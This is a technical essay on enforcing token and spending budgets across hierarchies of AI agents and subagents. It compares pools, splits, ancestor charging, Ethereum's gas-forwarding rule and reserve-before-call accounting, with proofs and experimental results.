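An account-wide cap does not give each job a budget. Suppose jobs A and B share an account with a monthly cap of $1,000, and the operator expects A to cost $50 and B to cost $100. The provider enforces only the combined limit. If B goes wrong and spends $960, more than nine times its expected cost, the provider stops both jobs once A has spent $40. Job A then fails even though it stayed within its expected cost.

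A limit on a workspace or project has the same problem if several jobs share it. According to *Manage Workspace usage and limits*, from the model provider Mistral AI, a workspace that reaches its monthly limit loses API access until the next month or until an administrator raises the limit. Every job in the workspace stops, whichever one caused the spending.

Giving each job its own workspace or project would separate the charges, but this works best for a few long jobs. Anthropic allows 100 active workspaces per organisation by default. The spending limits are also monthly, so a job with a $100 limit that runs from November 30 to December 1 could spend $100 in each month. An operator with many short jobs needs a separate ledger for each one, with the provider's limit as a backup.

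| Resource | How the tree uses it | Best place to measure | What this place can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, output and reasoning tokens | Uses up | Gateway, checked against the provider's records | Requests sent directly to a provider |
| Money for models | Uses up | Gateway, with a hard limit at the provider behind it | Models whose price the gateway does not know |
| Model calls | Uses up | Gateway | Calls to a model on the agents' own machine |
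| Tool calls | Uses up | Runtime | Actions that a script takes after it starts |
| Elapsed time | Uses up | Runtime | Programs that continue after their agent stops |
| Processor time | Uses up | Kernel | Work on other machines |
| Memory | Occupies and releases | Kernel | Memory on other machines |
| Paid outside services | Uses up | Gateway that holds the service's key | Charges that the service adds later |

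## Dividing one budget among an agent and its descendants

Once every charge is recorded in the right job's ledger, the operator can enforce the job's total budget, but must also decide how much of it each agent may use. There are three main designs. In a shared pool, all agents draw on one balance. In a split, a parent gives each child an allowance, which the software subtracts from the parent's balance. In ancestor charging, every agent has its own cap, and each charge counts against the caps of the agent that incurred it and all the agents above it.

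### Pool, split and ancestor charging

Suppose a job has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, and the main agent starts three subagents to search the code, edit it and test it. Under a split, the main agent gives each subagent 300,000 tokens and keeps 100,000. The search agent uses 120,000, the editing agent 300,000 and the test agent 80,000. Each returns its unused tokens when it finishes.

| Event | Main agent's balance | Held by subagents | Spent |
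|---|---|---|---|
| Job starts | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Main agent gives three allowances | 100,000 | 900,000 | 0 |
| Search agent returns 180,000 | 280,000 | 600,000 | 120,000 |
| Editing agent returns nothing | 280,000 | 300,000 | 420,000 |
| Test agent returns 220,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |

The subagents return 400,000 tokens in total, which leaves the main agent with 500,000. Every row adds up to 1,000,000, so any other sum would mean the ledger has an error. The example leaves out the main agent's own use, which would be subtracted from its balance.

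Splitting a budget can leave stranded allowance, which one agent holds but does not need while another runs short. If the editing agent had needed 350,000 tokens, it would still have stopped at 300,000, even though the other two subagents were holding 400,000 that they would never use. The main agent could give it another 50,000 from its own balance if the software lets a parent add to a running child's allowance. Starting a new editing agent instead would use more tokens, because it would have to read the code again.

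A shared pool leaves no budget stuck with an agent that doesn't need it, but one agent can use up what the others need. If the editing agent gets stuck in a loop, it can use the whole million, and every other agent has to stop. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000. A pool would have capped the bill, but the loop could have used up the money meant for the other two agents. Under a split, it could have used only the allowances of the two agents in it. A pool also has to prevent the race between siblings that check the balance at the same moment.

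Ancestor charging allows the children's caps to add up to more than the parent's budget. Suppose each subagent has a cap of 500,000 tokens and the whole job has a budget of 1,000,000. The editing agent can then use the 350,000 it needs, and a subagent stuck in a loop stops at 500,000. But a cap does not guarantee an agent any tokens. If the search and editing agents use 500,000 each, the test agent gets none.

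This design also needs more bookkeeping. In a tree with three generations of subagents, a charge from the last generation changes four balances, and the software must update all four or none. Every charge in the job changes the main agent's balance, so that balance can become a bottleneck.

*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, combines a split with ancestor charging. It reserves each child's limits out of the parent's remaining budget and also debits the child's spending from the parent's budget. A ledger that tracked both with a single number would count the same money twice. If a parent with $1,000 reserves $300 for a child, $700 remains. If the child then spends $120 and the ledger subtracts that too, the parent appears to have $580 free when it still has $700. The ledger therefore needs separate entries for reserved and spent money, so that it can move the $120 from one to the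 other.

Some systems require only that limits never rise as work passes down the tree. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings, including delegation depth, irreversible effects and compute, and each can only decrease from one agent to the next. This rule is enough to limit depth, because three children can have the same depth limit without making the tree any deeper, but it doesn't limit total compute. A parent with 1,000,000 tokens could give three children 900,000 each, and together they could spend 2,700,000 even though each child's limit is lower than the parent's. The software would also have to add up the compute used across the whole session.

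### The conservation rule and its proof

A split is safe if it follows the rule given earlier, that a parent's own use plus its children's allowances may not exceed its budget. In symbols, let B_A be the budget of agent A, c_A the amount that A uses itself, and B_k the allowance of its child k. For every agent A and every resource,

c_A + Σ B_k ≤ B_A,

where the sum covers all of A's children. When a child finishes and returns what it has left, the ledger replaces its allowance with the amount that the child and its descendants used. In the example, the left side is 900,000 while the subagents hold their allowances and 500,000 after all three have finished, so the main agent can then give out another 500,000.

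Let T_A be the total used by A and all its descendants. We prove by induction that T_A ≤ B_A for every agent A, starting with agents that have no children and working up the tree.

1. If A has no children, then T_A = c_A, and the rule gives c_A ≤ B_A.
2. If A has children, suppose the claim holds for each of them, so that T_k ≤ B_k. Then T_A = c_A + Σ T_k ≤ c_A + Σ B_k ≤ B_A.
3. The claim therefore holds for each generation in turn, up to the main agent. The whole tree uses at most the main agent's budget.

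The proof assumes that the tree is finite and that every charge belongs to exactly one agent, so a script's use counts toward c_A for the agent that launched it. It also assumes that allowances are never negative and that a child returns unused budget at most once, which is hard to ensure when messages get lost. The software must apply the rule every time an agent spends, because c_A keeps growing after the parent has handed out the allowances.

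A budget check can easily leave out the parent's own use. Software might check only that the children's allowances total no more than the parent's budget and, separately, that no agent uses more than its own budget. A main agent with 1,000,000 tokens could then spend all of them and also give 1,000,000 to its children, who could do the same. Each generation could use the full budget, so a tree with d generations of subagents could use (d + 1) times the budget. With three generations of subagents, that is 4,000,000 tokens.

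Both of the main papers state the weaker rule in places. A diagram in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* presents it as sufficient. The proof in that paper's appendix starts from the weaker rule, arrives at a bound that is too large, and then adds the parent's own cost to fix it. Ye and Tan require the budgets of subcontracts to fit within the parent's, and set aside a reserve for coordination. The reserve covers the parent's own spending only if the software stops the parent from spending more than the reserve.

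Zhu and Wang point out that branches of delegation can join, as when an editing agent and a reviewing agent both pass work to the same test agent. If each parent contributes 50,000 tokens, the ledger has to record the two amounts separately so that it can return unused tokens to the right parent. With ancestor charging, a carelessly written program could charge the main agent twice for one test, once through each parent.

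### Checking a planned tree before it runs

If a job's agents are chosen in advance, the software can apply the conservation rule before any of them starts. The system in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* examines the code that a task will affect and decides whether to use one agent or several. It then checks the planned tree's budgets in a single pass, in time proportional to the number of tasks plus the links between them. If the plan breaks the rule, the system rejects it before paying for any model calls. A check made only while the job runs might not find the problem until the agents had spent most of the money.

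Each budget in this system is a vector with six entries. The paper gives an example with a main agent and three subagents.

| Resource | Main agent's budget | Sum of three children's budgets | Left for main agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tool calls | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Tokens | 500,000 | 160,000 | 340,000 |
| Seconds | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| Retries | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Handoffs | 3 | 2 | 1 |

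The plan satisfies the weaker rule because no sum exceeds the main agent's budget. But it leaves the main agent no iterations, so taking even one step to combine the results would break the full rule. To allow that step, the operator would have to raise the main agent's limit or reduce a child's.

An advance check also has to include the main agent's own use, which has not happened yet. The proof in the paper assumes that every tool call has a fixed, known cost. Model calls do not, so for variable costs the authors give a bound on the chance of an overrun. If an agent takes at most 50 steps of up to 6,000 tokens each, and its expected use is within its budget, the chance that it exceeds the budget by t tokens or more is at most

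exp(−2t² / (50 × 6,000²)).

Under the formula, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens has at most a 0.0015% chance of using twice its budget. But the bound on its chance of overrunning by 10,000 tokens is 89%, which gives the operator almost no assurance.

The proof also assumes that the software never lets an agent exceed its own budget, but the published algorithm does not ensure this. Before each step, it checks only whether the agent has already reached a limit. An agent that has made 49 of its 50 permitted tool calls can take another step, and if that step includes three calls, the agent ends with 52.

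The system stayed within budget on all five of the small multi-agent jobs used to test it. The jobs used about 6,000 tokens each on average, less than the smallest preset allowance for a single agent, so they probably never came close to the token limits. If the model decides during a job whether to start more subagents, the software would also have to repeat the check whenever the model adds one.

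### Splits and pools in existing software

*Concordat* splits budgets for tokens, tool calls and dollars. Its software deducts the tokens used after each model response and caps the next response at the number of tokens left. It does not cap the input, so an agent with 5,000 tokens left could still send a 60,000-token conversation.

Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, which could enlarge a parent's budget. Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and non-negative. Requiring finite amounts also excludes "not a number", a special value in most programming languages for which every greater-than or less-than comparison is false. A check that only refuses allowances larger than the balance would let that value through. Version 0.0.3 also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. The library does not know model prices, so the application has to charge dollars itself,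 and if the developer forgets, the dollar budget never falls.

A compiler can catch some of these mistakes before the software runs. Khan wrote a budgeting library in Rust, whose compiler can treat a budget as a value that the program may use at most once. If a parent hands over an allowance and later tries to spend it, the program fails to compile. Khan notes that a correctly written counter enforces the cap just as well. The compiler, however, also prevents developers from accidentally building a program with this mistake. The protection covers only a single program, because the compiler cannot tell whether a message to another machine delivers the same allowance twice.

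Docker Agent lets agents share a budget instead of splitting it among them. Besides the budget for the whole run, operators can define named budgets and list them under the agents that should share them. In one example, the main agent and a researcher both list a budget named `shell-work`, which allows them a combined $0.03 and 8,000 tokens.

An agent can list several named budgets, and each charge counts against all of them and against the budget for the run. This is similar to ancestor charging, except that the groups of agents that share a budget need not follow the tree. If an operator misspells a budget's name, the software rejects the configuration instead of running the agent without that limit.

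When any named budget runs out, Docker Agent stops the entire run. If the researcher has a separate limit of one minute, reaching that limit also stops the main agent, even if the main agent has budget left. If the budget were split, only a child that used up its share would have to stop.

### Ethereum's rule for inherited budgets

Ethereum, a public network of computers that runs programs called smart contracts, has used inherited budgets for about a decade. Each transaction has a limit on gas, the unit in which the network charges for computation. When one contract calls another, it passes on some of its remaining gas, and the second contract can pass part of that to any contract it calls.

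In Ethereum, a call may pass on at most 63/64 of the remaining gas. *EIP-150*, which introduced the rule, defines the maximum as N − ⌊N/64⌋, where N is the caller's remaining gas after charges for the call itself and any extra memory. A contract with 6,400,000 gas left after those charges can therefore pass on at most 6,300,000 and must keep at least 100,000. The rule was part of an upgrade that the Ethereum Foundation (2016) announced in October of that year in response to attacks on the network. The upgrade also raised the gas charged for several operations to match the work they require.

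The gas the caller keeps lets it respond if the called contract runs out. The rule also limits how deeply calls can nest, because after k nested calls at most (63/64)^k of the gas remains. At 1,024 calls, the network's depth limit, this is about a ten-millionth. Before the rule, an attacker could nest calls almost to that limit to make the next contract's own calls fail. The right fraction depends on the size of the budget. According to *Gas Forwarding*, the MegaETH network allows gas budgets so large that 63/64 would make the attack possible again, so it caps each call at 98/100 of the remaining gas. With 10 billion gas, for example, the 63/64 rule could leave about 990 at a depth of 1,024, enough for another call, which requires 700 under *EIP-150*. The 98/100 rule would leave about 10, which is too little.

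If a contract asks to pass on more gas than the maximum, Ethereum's reference code reduces the amount without reporting an error. The called contract may then start with too little gas and fail partway through. A later Ethereum Improvement Proposal would let callers demand an exact amount and cancel the operation if it is not available. Cancelling is usually better for agents too, because a subagent that starts with half the tokens it needs may use them all and produce nothing useful.

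In *EIP-8037*, Silva, Perez and colleagues (2025) write that a called contract returns unused gas after finishing normally or deliberately undoing its work, but loses it after a more serious error. They also propose a separate reserve of gas for storing data, which the caller would pass on in full and get back when the call ended. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026), developers plan to activate the upgrade containing this proposal on a test network on December 15, but have not set a date for the main network.

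Ethereum's fraction would not suit most agent trees. A contract waits for each call to finish and gets the unused gas back before it makes the next one, whereas agents often run several children at once. If a parent with 1,000,000 tokens gave each of three children the maximum in turn, they would receive 984,375, 15,381 and 241 tokens. Even with one child, the parent would keep only 15,625, too few to resend a 60,000-token conversation and use the child's answer. An agent's reserve should therefore depend on how many steps it has left and how long its conversation is.

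### Agent Contracts and its experiments

Ye and Tan recommend reserving 10–15% of the budget for coordination and unexpected resource use. In their framework, each agent works under a contract that lists its inputs, required outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. An agent that delegates work writes a subcontract for each child, and a child with permission to delegate can do the same.

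They give three rules for dividing what remains after the reserve. With equal allocation, each of n agents receives (B − B_reserve)/n, which suits jobs whose parts are hard to compare in advance. With a budget of 1,000,000 tokens and a 10% reserve, three agents receive 300,000 each, as in the earlier example. Proportional allocation gives agent j a share based on a weight ω_j, its estimated difficulty:

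b_j = (ω_j / Σ ω_k) × (B − B_reserve).

If the search, editing and test agents have weights of 1, 3 and 2, they receive 150,000, 450,000 and 300,000 tokens, which would have covered the 350,000 the editing agent needed. But a poor estimate can make matters worse. A weight of 0.5 for the search agent would have given it about 82,000 tokens when it needed 120,000. With negotiated allocation, the agents request budgets up to a cap, and a coordinator decides how much each one gets.

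When an agent finishes, its unused budget goes into a shared pool for agents that need more. The pool holds the reserve plus everything finished agents have returned, which is 100,000 + 400,000 = 500,000 in the example. Ye and Tan's formula does not subtract what the coordinator spends from the reserve, so the ledger has to do that separately.

Ye and Tan tested these rules on 50 research topics. For each topic, one agent searched for information, another analysed it and a third wrote a report. In one condition, the agents' combined token allowances could not exceed 100,000, the search agent could make at most six web searches, and the prompts stated the budget. In the other, the agents had no limits.

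Ye and Tan report zero conservation violations in the 50 limited runs, meaning that the software never allocated more than the total budget. Individual agents could still exceed their allowances. In the same trial, an agent with 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. If the other two agents had held the remaining 60,000 and used all of it, the job would have reached 116,000 tokens with no violation by this measure. Ye and Tan do not report whether total use for that topic exceeded 100,000.

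Several language models judged the quality of the reports. The variance in quality was 26.7 times lower with limits, but most of the difference came from one unlimited run that failed badly. Without that run, the variance was only 1.4 times lower, and Ye and Tan put the probability of a real reduction at 88.5%.

The coding trial described earlier used 70 programming problems, 31 easy and 39 medium, all released after the model's training data ended. The reviewing agent tested the code and either approved it or asked for changes.

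| Measure | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum iterations | 6 | 3 |
| Budget shown in prompts | No | Yes |
| Mean tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Mean model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The trial changed the prompts, the iteration cap and the token cap together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. The published variance does show that the token cap never stopped a run. The 70 limited runs had a variance of 10.1 million, so none can have used more than about 26,000 tokens above the mean. The largest therefore used fewer than 30,000 tokens, well below the cap of 50,000.

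The reduction must have come from the other changes. Limited runs made half as many model calls, and the average call used about 770 tokens instead of 3,850. Fewer iterations would explain some of the drop in tokens per call, because later calls include more of the conversation. The prompts may also have led the agents to write less.

The agents solved 42 problems without limits and 37 with them. The difference had a p-value of 0.13, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly a 16-point loss to a 2-point gain, so the result does not show that the limits were harmless.

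Ye and Tan also gave a model 50 logic puzzles. It solved 70% with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86% with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit. It ran out of time in 26% of the runs with the shorter limit and 10% of those with the longer one. If all those runs counted as failures, the model gave wrong answers on only 4% of the puzzles in each setting, and timeouts account for the whole difference in success. Ye and Tan present that difference as a trade-off between quality and resources.

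In 24 tasks that involved writing urgent public messages during a crisis, agents with a quality target and an iteration limit used 23% fewer tokens, with no detectable difference in quality. One agent without limits kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

### How large a budget to set

A budget that is too small leaves the operator paying for unfinished work, and one that is too large may stop a runaway job too late to save much money. An operator can estimate an agent's allowance from the number of steps it will take. If each step adds *a* tokens to the conversation, and the program resends the whole conversation at each step, *s* steps use *a* × *s*(*s* + 1)/2 input tokens. At 2,000 tokens a step, 16 steps use 272,000 tokens and 32 steps use 1,056,000, so doubling the steps takes almost four times the allowance.

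By the same arithmetic, delegation can reduce the total. One agent that takes 48 steps uses 2,352,000 input tokens, while three agents that each take 16 steps use 816,000 in total. The reduction is smaller if all three have to read the same files first, or if each begins with a copy of the parent's conversation.

The limits on different resources also have to be set together. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* describes a system with three preset budgets for an agent: 10,000 tokens with 5 iterations, 100,000 with 15, and 500,000 with 30. If each iteration is one step that adds 2,000 tokens to the context, and each step is charged for the whole context, these budgets allow only 2, 9 and 21 complete steps. The agent would run out of tokens before reaching the iteration limit in all three cases.

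The number of children to plan for depends on the model. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test on accounting work, Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs and averaged 4.9 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B delegated in 12–13% of runs and averaged 0.2 to 0.4 subagents per task. An operator who divided 900,000 tokens equally among five expected children would give each 180,000, but with Gemini or Qwen most of those tokens would usually go unused. Heavier delegation did not bring clear gains in quality, and the paper attributes the heavier delegation to the models' preferences. A budget based on how many subagents a model tends to start may therefore reserve tokens for delegation that the job does not need.

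Measurements from earlier jobs give a better estimate than the formula, provided the operator looks at more than the average. In Ye and Tan's coding trial, the runs without limits averaged 34,606 tokens with a standard deviation of about 72,700, so a few very large runs must have accounted for much of the total. An operator could run a sample of typical jobs under a generous limit and choose a budget that would have covered, say, 95% of the successful ones. The operator could then examine the jobs that this budget would have stopped, because some may be difficult tasks that are worth the money.

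The value of a finished task matters as much as the number of tokens. In the same trial, the runs without limits used about 2.18 million more tokens and solved five more problems. At $10 per million tokens, the extra tokens would cost about $22, or $4.36 for each additional problem. If the difference in success was real, that is cheap when a failure takes an hour of an engineer's time, but expensive when the agent can try again later.

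Ye and Tan cite research by Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that allowing agents more tool calls did not by itself improve their results, but did help when the agents also knew how much of their budget remained. Ye and Tan suggest adding the remaining budget to the prompt and warning an agent when it has used 80% of any resource, so it can finish with a partial result. They also cite evidence that models often exceed tight limits stated in a prompt, so the software still has to enforce the limit.

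The software should enforce a limit lower than the operator's absolute maximum. Docker advises leaving some headroom because its software checks spending only between turns, and its sample error message shows a run that stopped at $0.0312 with a limit of $0.0300. The margin has to grow with the number of agents working at once. If five agents can each have a call of up to 40,000 tokens in progress, a job that must never exceed 1,000,000 tokens should stop making new calls at 800,000.

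## Reserving the cost before each call

A fixed margin must always be large enough for the worst case. In the last example, the job stops making calls at 800,000 tokens even if only one of the five agents is working and a margin of 40,000 would be enough. Software can match the margin to the calls in progress by reserving, just before each call, the most tokens that call could use, then returning any it didn't use.

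### Why a check after each call permits overshoot

Ye and Tan point out that software receives a call's token count only after the call returns. Even when the answer arrives piece by piece, the total usually comes at the end. Software that compares past spending with the budget can therefore refuse the next call but cannot stop one that is already running.

The possible overshoot depends on how many calls run at once. Let B be the budget, m the most that one call can cost, and n the greatest number of calls in progress at the same time. Suppose the software allows a call whenever recorded spending U is below B, and consider the last call it allows. At that moment U < B, and at most n calls are in progress, including this one. Each adds at most m, and no call starts afterwards, so the final total is less than

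B + n × m.

The total can come very close to this bound if n agents all start a call when the budget is almost used up. With a budget of $10 and 20 agents whose calls can cost $1 each, the job could spend almost $30.

The overshoot does not shrink with the budget, so it is proportionally largest for small budgets. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) describes runs with a one-cent limit that stopped only after their estimated usage had reached 48 and 40 cents. The company's protocol described the limit as a reservation, but the records showed that the runs stopped after crossing it.

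Before sending a call, the software can often calculate the most that call could cost, because it writes the request and can limit the length of the answer. Ye and Tan conclude that their contracts cannot prevent a single expensive call from exceeding the budget, which is true of a monitor that checks only past usage.

### Reserve, call, settle

The algorithm has five steps.

1. Estimate the most the call could cost. Multiply the greatest possible number of input tokens by the input price, and the request's output limit by the output price, then add the two.
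2. Check whether this amount fits in the budget and, if so, record it in the ledger as a reservation. Both actions must form a single step that no other agent can interrupt. If the amount does not fit, refuse the call.
3. Send the request with the same output limit that the estimate used.
4. When the response arrives, replace the reservation with the measured cost.
5. Return the difference to the balance, where other agents can use it.

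If U is the spending already settled, r_1 to r_k are the reservations for calls in progress, and r is the new reservation, the test in step 2 is

U + r_1 + … + r_k + r ≤ B.

Suppose two agents share a $3.00 budget and have spent $1.20 of it. Each wants to send 60,000 input tokens and allow up to 8,000 tokens of output. At the Fable 5.1 prices given earlier, each call could cost up to $0.60 + $0.40 = $1.00.

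| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents are idle | $1.20 | $0.00 | $1.80 |
| Agent A reserves $1.00 | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Agent B asks for $1.00 and has to wait | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Agent A's answer has 2,000 tokens, so its call costs $0.70 | $1.90 | $0.00 | $1.10 |
| Agent B asks again and reserves $1.00 | $1.90 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Agent B's answer has 1,000 tokens, so its call costs $0.65 | $2.55 | $0.00 | $0.45 |

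The estimate has to use the highest price that could apply. If the request may write text to the provider's cache, the ordinary input price is too low.

*Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) proves that this method keeps spending within the budget if no call costs more than its reservation. The total of spending and reservations starts at zero, the test in step 2 never lets it exceed B, and under that condition settlement never raises it. If some calls cost more than their reservations, the overshoot is at most the sum of the excess amounts. Good estimates can therefore keep the overshoot close to zero however many agents run at once, whereas under a check after each call it grows with n.

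Syed and Silaghi tested their software with groups of processes that shared a PostgreSQL database and tried to reserve at the same moment. None of the 122 groups that met the proof's conditions exceeded its limit. Three weaker counters each overshot by a total of 280 units. One checked only after each call, another used a local lock, which does not stop workers elsewhere from reserving at the same time, and the third counted settled spending but not calls in progress. All the processes ran on one machine, so the test provides little evidence about delays or broken connections between machines.

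Some software checks that a call fits the budget before making it, but sets no money aside. This check refuses oversized calls early, but two agents can both pass it and then spend the same money. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes this check from a reservation. It also uses ancestor charging, so a reservation has to fit the budget of every ancestor.

Automatic retries can make a reservation too small. Zhang's software makes one reservation for each logical call, which may involve several attempts to reach the provider. Zhang warns that the resulting counts do not match the provider's bill. If software may send a $1.00 request three times and the provider could charge for each attempt, the software should reserve $3.00 or make a new reservation before each retry.

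If a call is refused, the software can wait for other calls to settle, lower the output limit until the call fits, or finish with what it has. *BOSS* (2026), a method that has a model answer a question several times and then picks one answer, makes a call only if the prompt and the longest permitted output fit in the remaining tokens. When another attempt won't fit, it normally returns the most common answer so far. BOSS can count the prompt exactly because it uses each model's own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

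### Three subagents and a budget of 60

In Khan's experiment on the race described earlier, three subagents each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the software estimated it at 31. Khan ran each design 30 times.

| Design | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool without a lock, in Python | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
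| Shared pool with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal split, in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal split, in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared pool with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, each subagent found 60 units in the pool, enough for a call estimated at 31, and together they spent 69. If they had taken turns, the same code would have allowed two calls and refused the third, because only 14 units would have remained. With other budgets, Khan found that the unlocked code overspent only when the budget was too small for all three calls, so a test with a budget of 100 will not reveal the problem.

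With a lock, the first subagent reserved 31 units and left 29, so the software refused the other two. This kept the job within budget but left part of the budget unused. Two calls would have cost only 46 units. The second would have fitted if its subagent had waited for the first to settle, because 37 units would then have been free. A shared pool therefore works better if a refused subagent can wait for the calls in progress to settle.

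The equal split gave each subagent 20 units, so none could make a call. A more accurate estimate would not have helped, because each call actually needed 23 units. The whole budget could have covered two calls. When the budget is tight, it is better to give fewer subagents enough for a call than to give every subagent a share too small to use.

With a budget of 100, each subagent received about 33 units, enough for the estimate of 31, and all three finished their calls. A locked pool of 100 would also have allowed all three calls, since their reservations total 93. If the subagents took turns, a pool of 77 would be enough, because the first two calls would use 46 units and the third would reserve 31.

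In the last row, Khan used a shorter prompt that cost only 1 unit, but the software still reserved 31. It therefore allowed one call, as the Python version did. The lock prevented the overshoot in both languages.

### Using the compiler to protect a budget

Rust normally gives each value a single owner. When a program passes a value to a function or another task, ownership moves with it, and the compiler rejects any later use of the value under its old name. A programmer can make a type copyable, but Khan's library does not do this for budgets.

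Each operation on a budget takes the old value and returns new ones. If a parent holds 100 units and splits off 33 for a child, it receives two new budgets, of 67 and 33, and the compiler rejects any further use of the original. The parent can then hand the 33 units to the child and merge whatever the child returns into its own budget.

Khan wrote three Rust versions of the faulty Python program, and the compiler rejected all of them. One passed the same budget to two children, and another spent the parent's original budget after splitting it. The compiler reported both as uses of a value that had already been moved. The third tried to copy the budget, but no copying function existed.

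A program may leave a budget unused. If a subagent fails and drops its budget, the job loses the unspent part but cannot overspend. Khan chose this rule over a stricter one that would require the program to account for every budget explicitly, even when it stops because of an unrelated error.

The running program, not the compiler, checks whether a call fits in the budget, using ordinary subtraction. A single agent therefore gains nothing from Rust's rules. In Khan's test, a four-line Python counter with the same estimates also stayed within budget in all 30 runs. With several subagents, the locked pools did as well as the Rust splits, so the compiler helps only by catching mistakes early.

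This protection doesn't cover a function that contacts a provider without asking for a budget. Any code that can create a new budget can also give itself more money, so Khan's library restricts which parts of a program may create budgets. None of the agent frameworks in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust, so most developers would have to use a lock or a database transaction.

### Comparison with five other methods

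Khan also compared the library with limits in existing software. The agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen limited the number of steps, iterations or turns. A cost callback, a function that runs after each model call and adds the call's cost to a total, stopped the agent once the total exceeded the limit. The LiteLLM proxy refused further requests once recorded spending exceeded the limit.

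Khan tested each method on a task in which an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 kept retrying a failed step, with a budget of two cents. All five existing methods exceeded the budget in 30 of 30 runs, and the library exceeded it in none.

Khan warns against reading these as 30 independent results. The runs were nearly identical because they used a temperature of zero, which makes a model almost always choose the most likely next word. It is safer to count each method as one observation. Better evidence comes from 160 runs of the library at four temperatures from 0 to 1, in which it never exceeded the budget or refused a call it should have allowed.

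Khan measured the size of the overshoots in a smaller experiment, setting a budget of $0.0054 and running each method up to ten times with each of three models. The table gives average spending as a share of the budget.

| Method | What it limits | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI | 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No run finished |
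| AutoGen | 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost callback | Money, after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM proxy | Money, after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's library | Money, before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The first three methods are not presented as ways to limit spending. Khan included them because developers use them for that purpose, and the results show why developers should not. With the same limit of four turns, one model used 32% of the budget and another used 908%.

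The cost callback and LiteLLM did much better, exceeding the budget by about the cost of the call that crossed the limit. The library stayed within budget, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 it did so by refusing every call, so the agent did no work. An operator comparing such methods should also check how many tasks each one finished.

When the check happened and how good the estimate was mattered more than the programming language. In another test, Ye and Tan's framework and a locked Python counter both refused calls before they were made and stayed within budget, as the library did. A Python imitation of the library with a cruder estimate reserved too little and spent 168% of the budget on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 153% on Llama.

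### The price of caution

Khan's library estimates input tokens from the number of bytes in the request, which is usually far more than the number of tokens. For Anthropic's models it then doubles the estimate, because the provider can bill for more than the visible text. The worst case Khan found was a request with nested tool descriptions, for which the undoubled estimate was too low by a factor of 1.88.

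| Estimator | Reserved as a multiple of actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Default, based on bytes | 6.20 on average, median 2.51 | None |
| Adaptive version | Median 2.11 | None |
| Exact token count | About 1.0–1.1 | 0.94–1.75 seconds |

Khan says the default typically reserves four to six times the actual cost. The median across 5,190 calls was only 2.51 times, so some calls with very high estimates must have raised the average. The exact count avoids most of the waste, but it would add three to six minutes to a job that makes 200 calls in a row. The count's accuracy also depends on the provider not changing its tokenizer during the job.

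Large reservations limit how many agents can work at once. If each call costs 10 cents, a $10 budget can cover 100 simultaneous calls with exact estimates, but only 20 if the software reserves five times the actual cost. Khan also calculates that an operator with a prepaid account who runs 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would reserve a total of $3,000 over the day. The software releases each reservation when its call settles, so it would hold far less than $3,000 at any moment unless most of the sessions ran at the same time.

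Reserving more than a call costs also leaves money unused at the end of a job. Khan added the library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and gave an agent 40 small tasks and a budget of five cents. The agent finished 22 tasks for $0.0404, and the library refused the other 18. Each finished task cost about $0.0018, but the library reserved about $0.0104, or 5.64 times as much. The remaining $0.0096 was too little for another reservation, although it would have paid for about five more tasks. These costs are the library's estimates, not billed amounts.

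The software could use more of the budget by switching to exact counts when little money remains. Most of the job would then run without the delay, and the last few calls would need smaller reservations.

Khan ran four subagents in Rig on one shared budget of five cents. They spent four cents in total and completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. Reservations kept the total within the limit but did not divide the budget evenly among the subagents.

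### Hidden reasoning and inaccurate usage reports

If the output limit does not cover hidden reasoning, a call can cost more than the amount reserved for it. Khan puts hidden reasoning at 5 to 50 times the visible output, so a reservation based only on the visible answer could be far too small.

OpenAI changed its output limit for this reason. In *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, Atty, an OpenAI employee, explains that the old setting, `max_tokens`, described both the tokens the model generated and the tokens the customer received. These numbers no longer matched with the o1 models, which generated reasoning that customers did not receive. OpenAI required a new setting for those models so that programs relying on the old meaning would not break. The `max_output_tokens` setting described in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* covers both the reasoning and the output customers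 receive.

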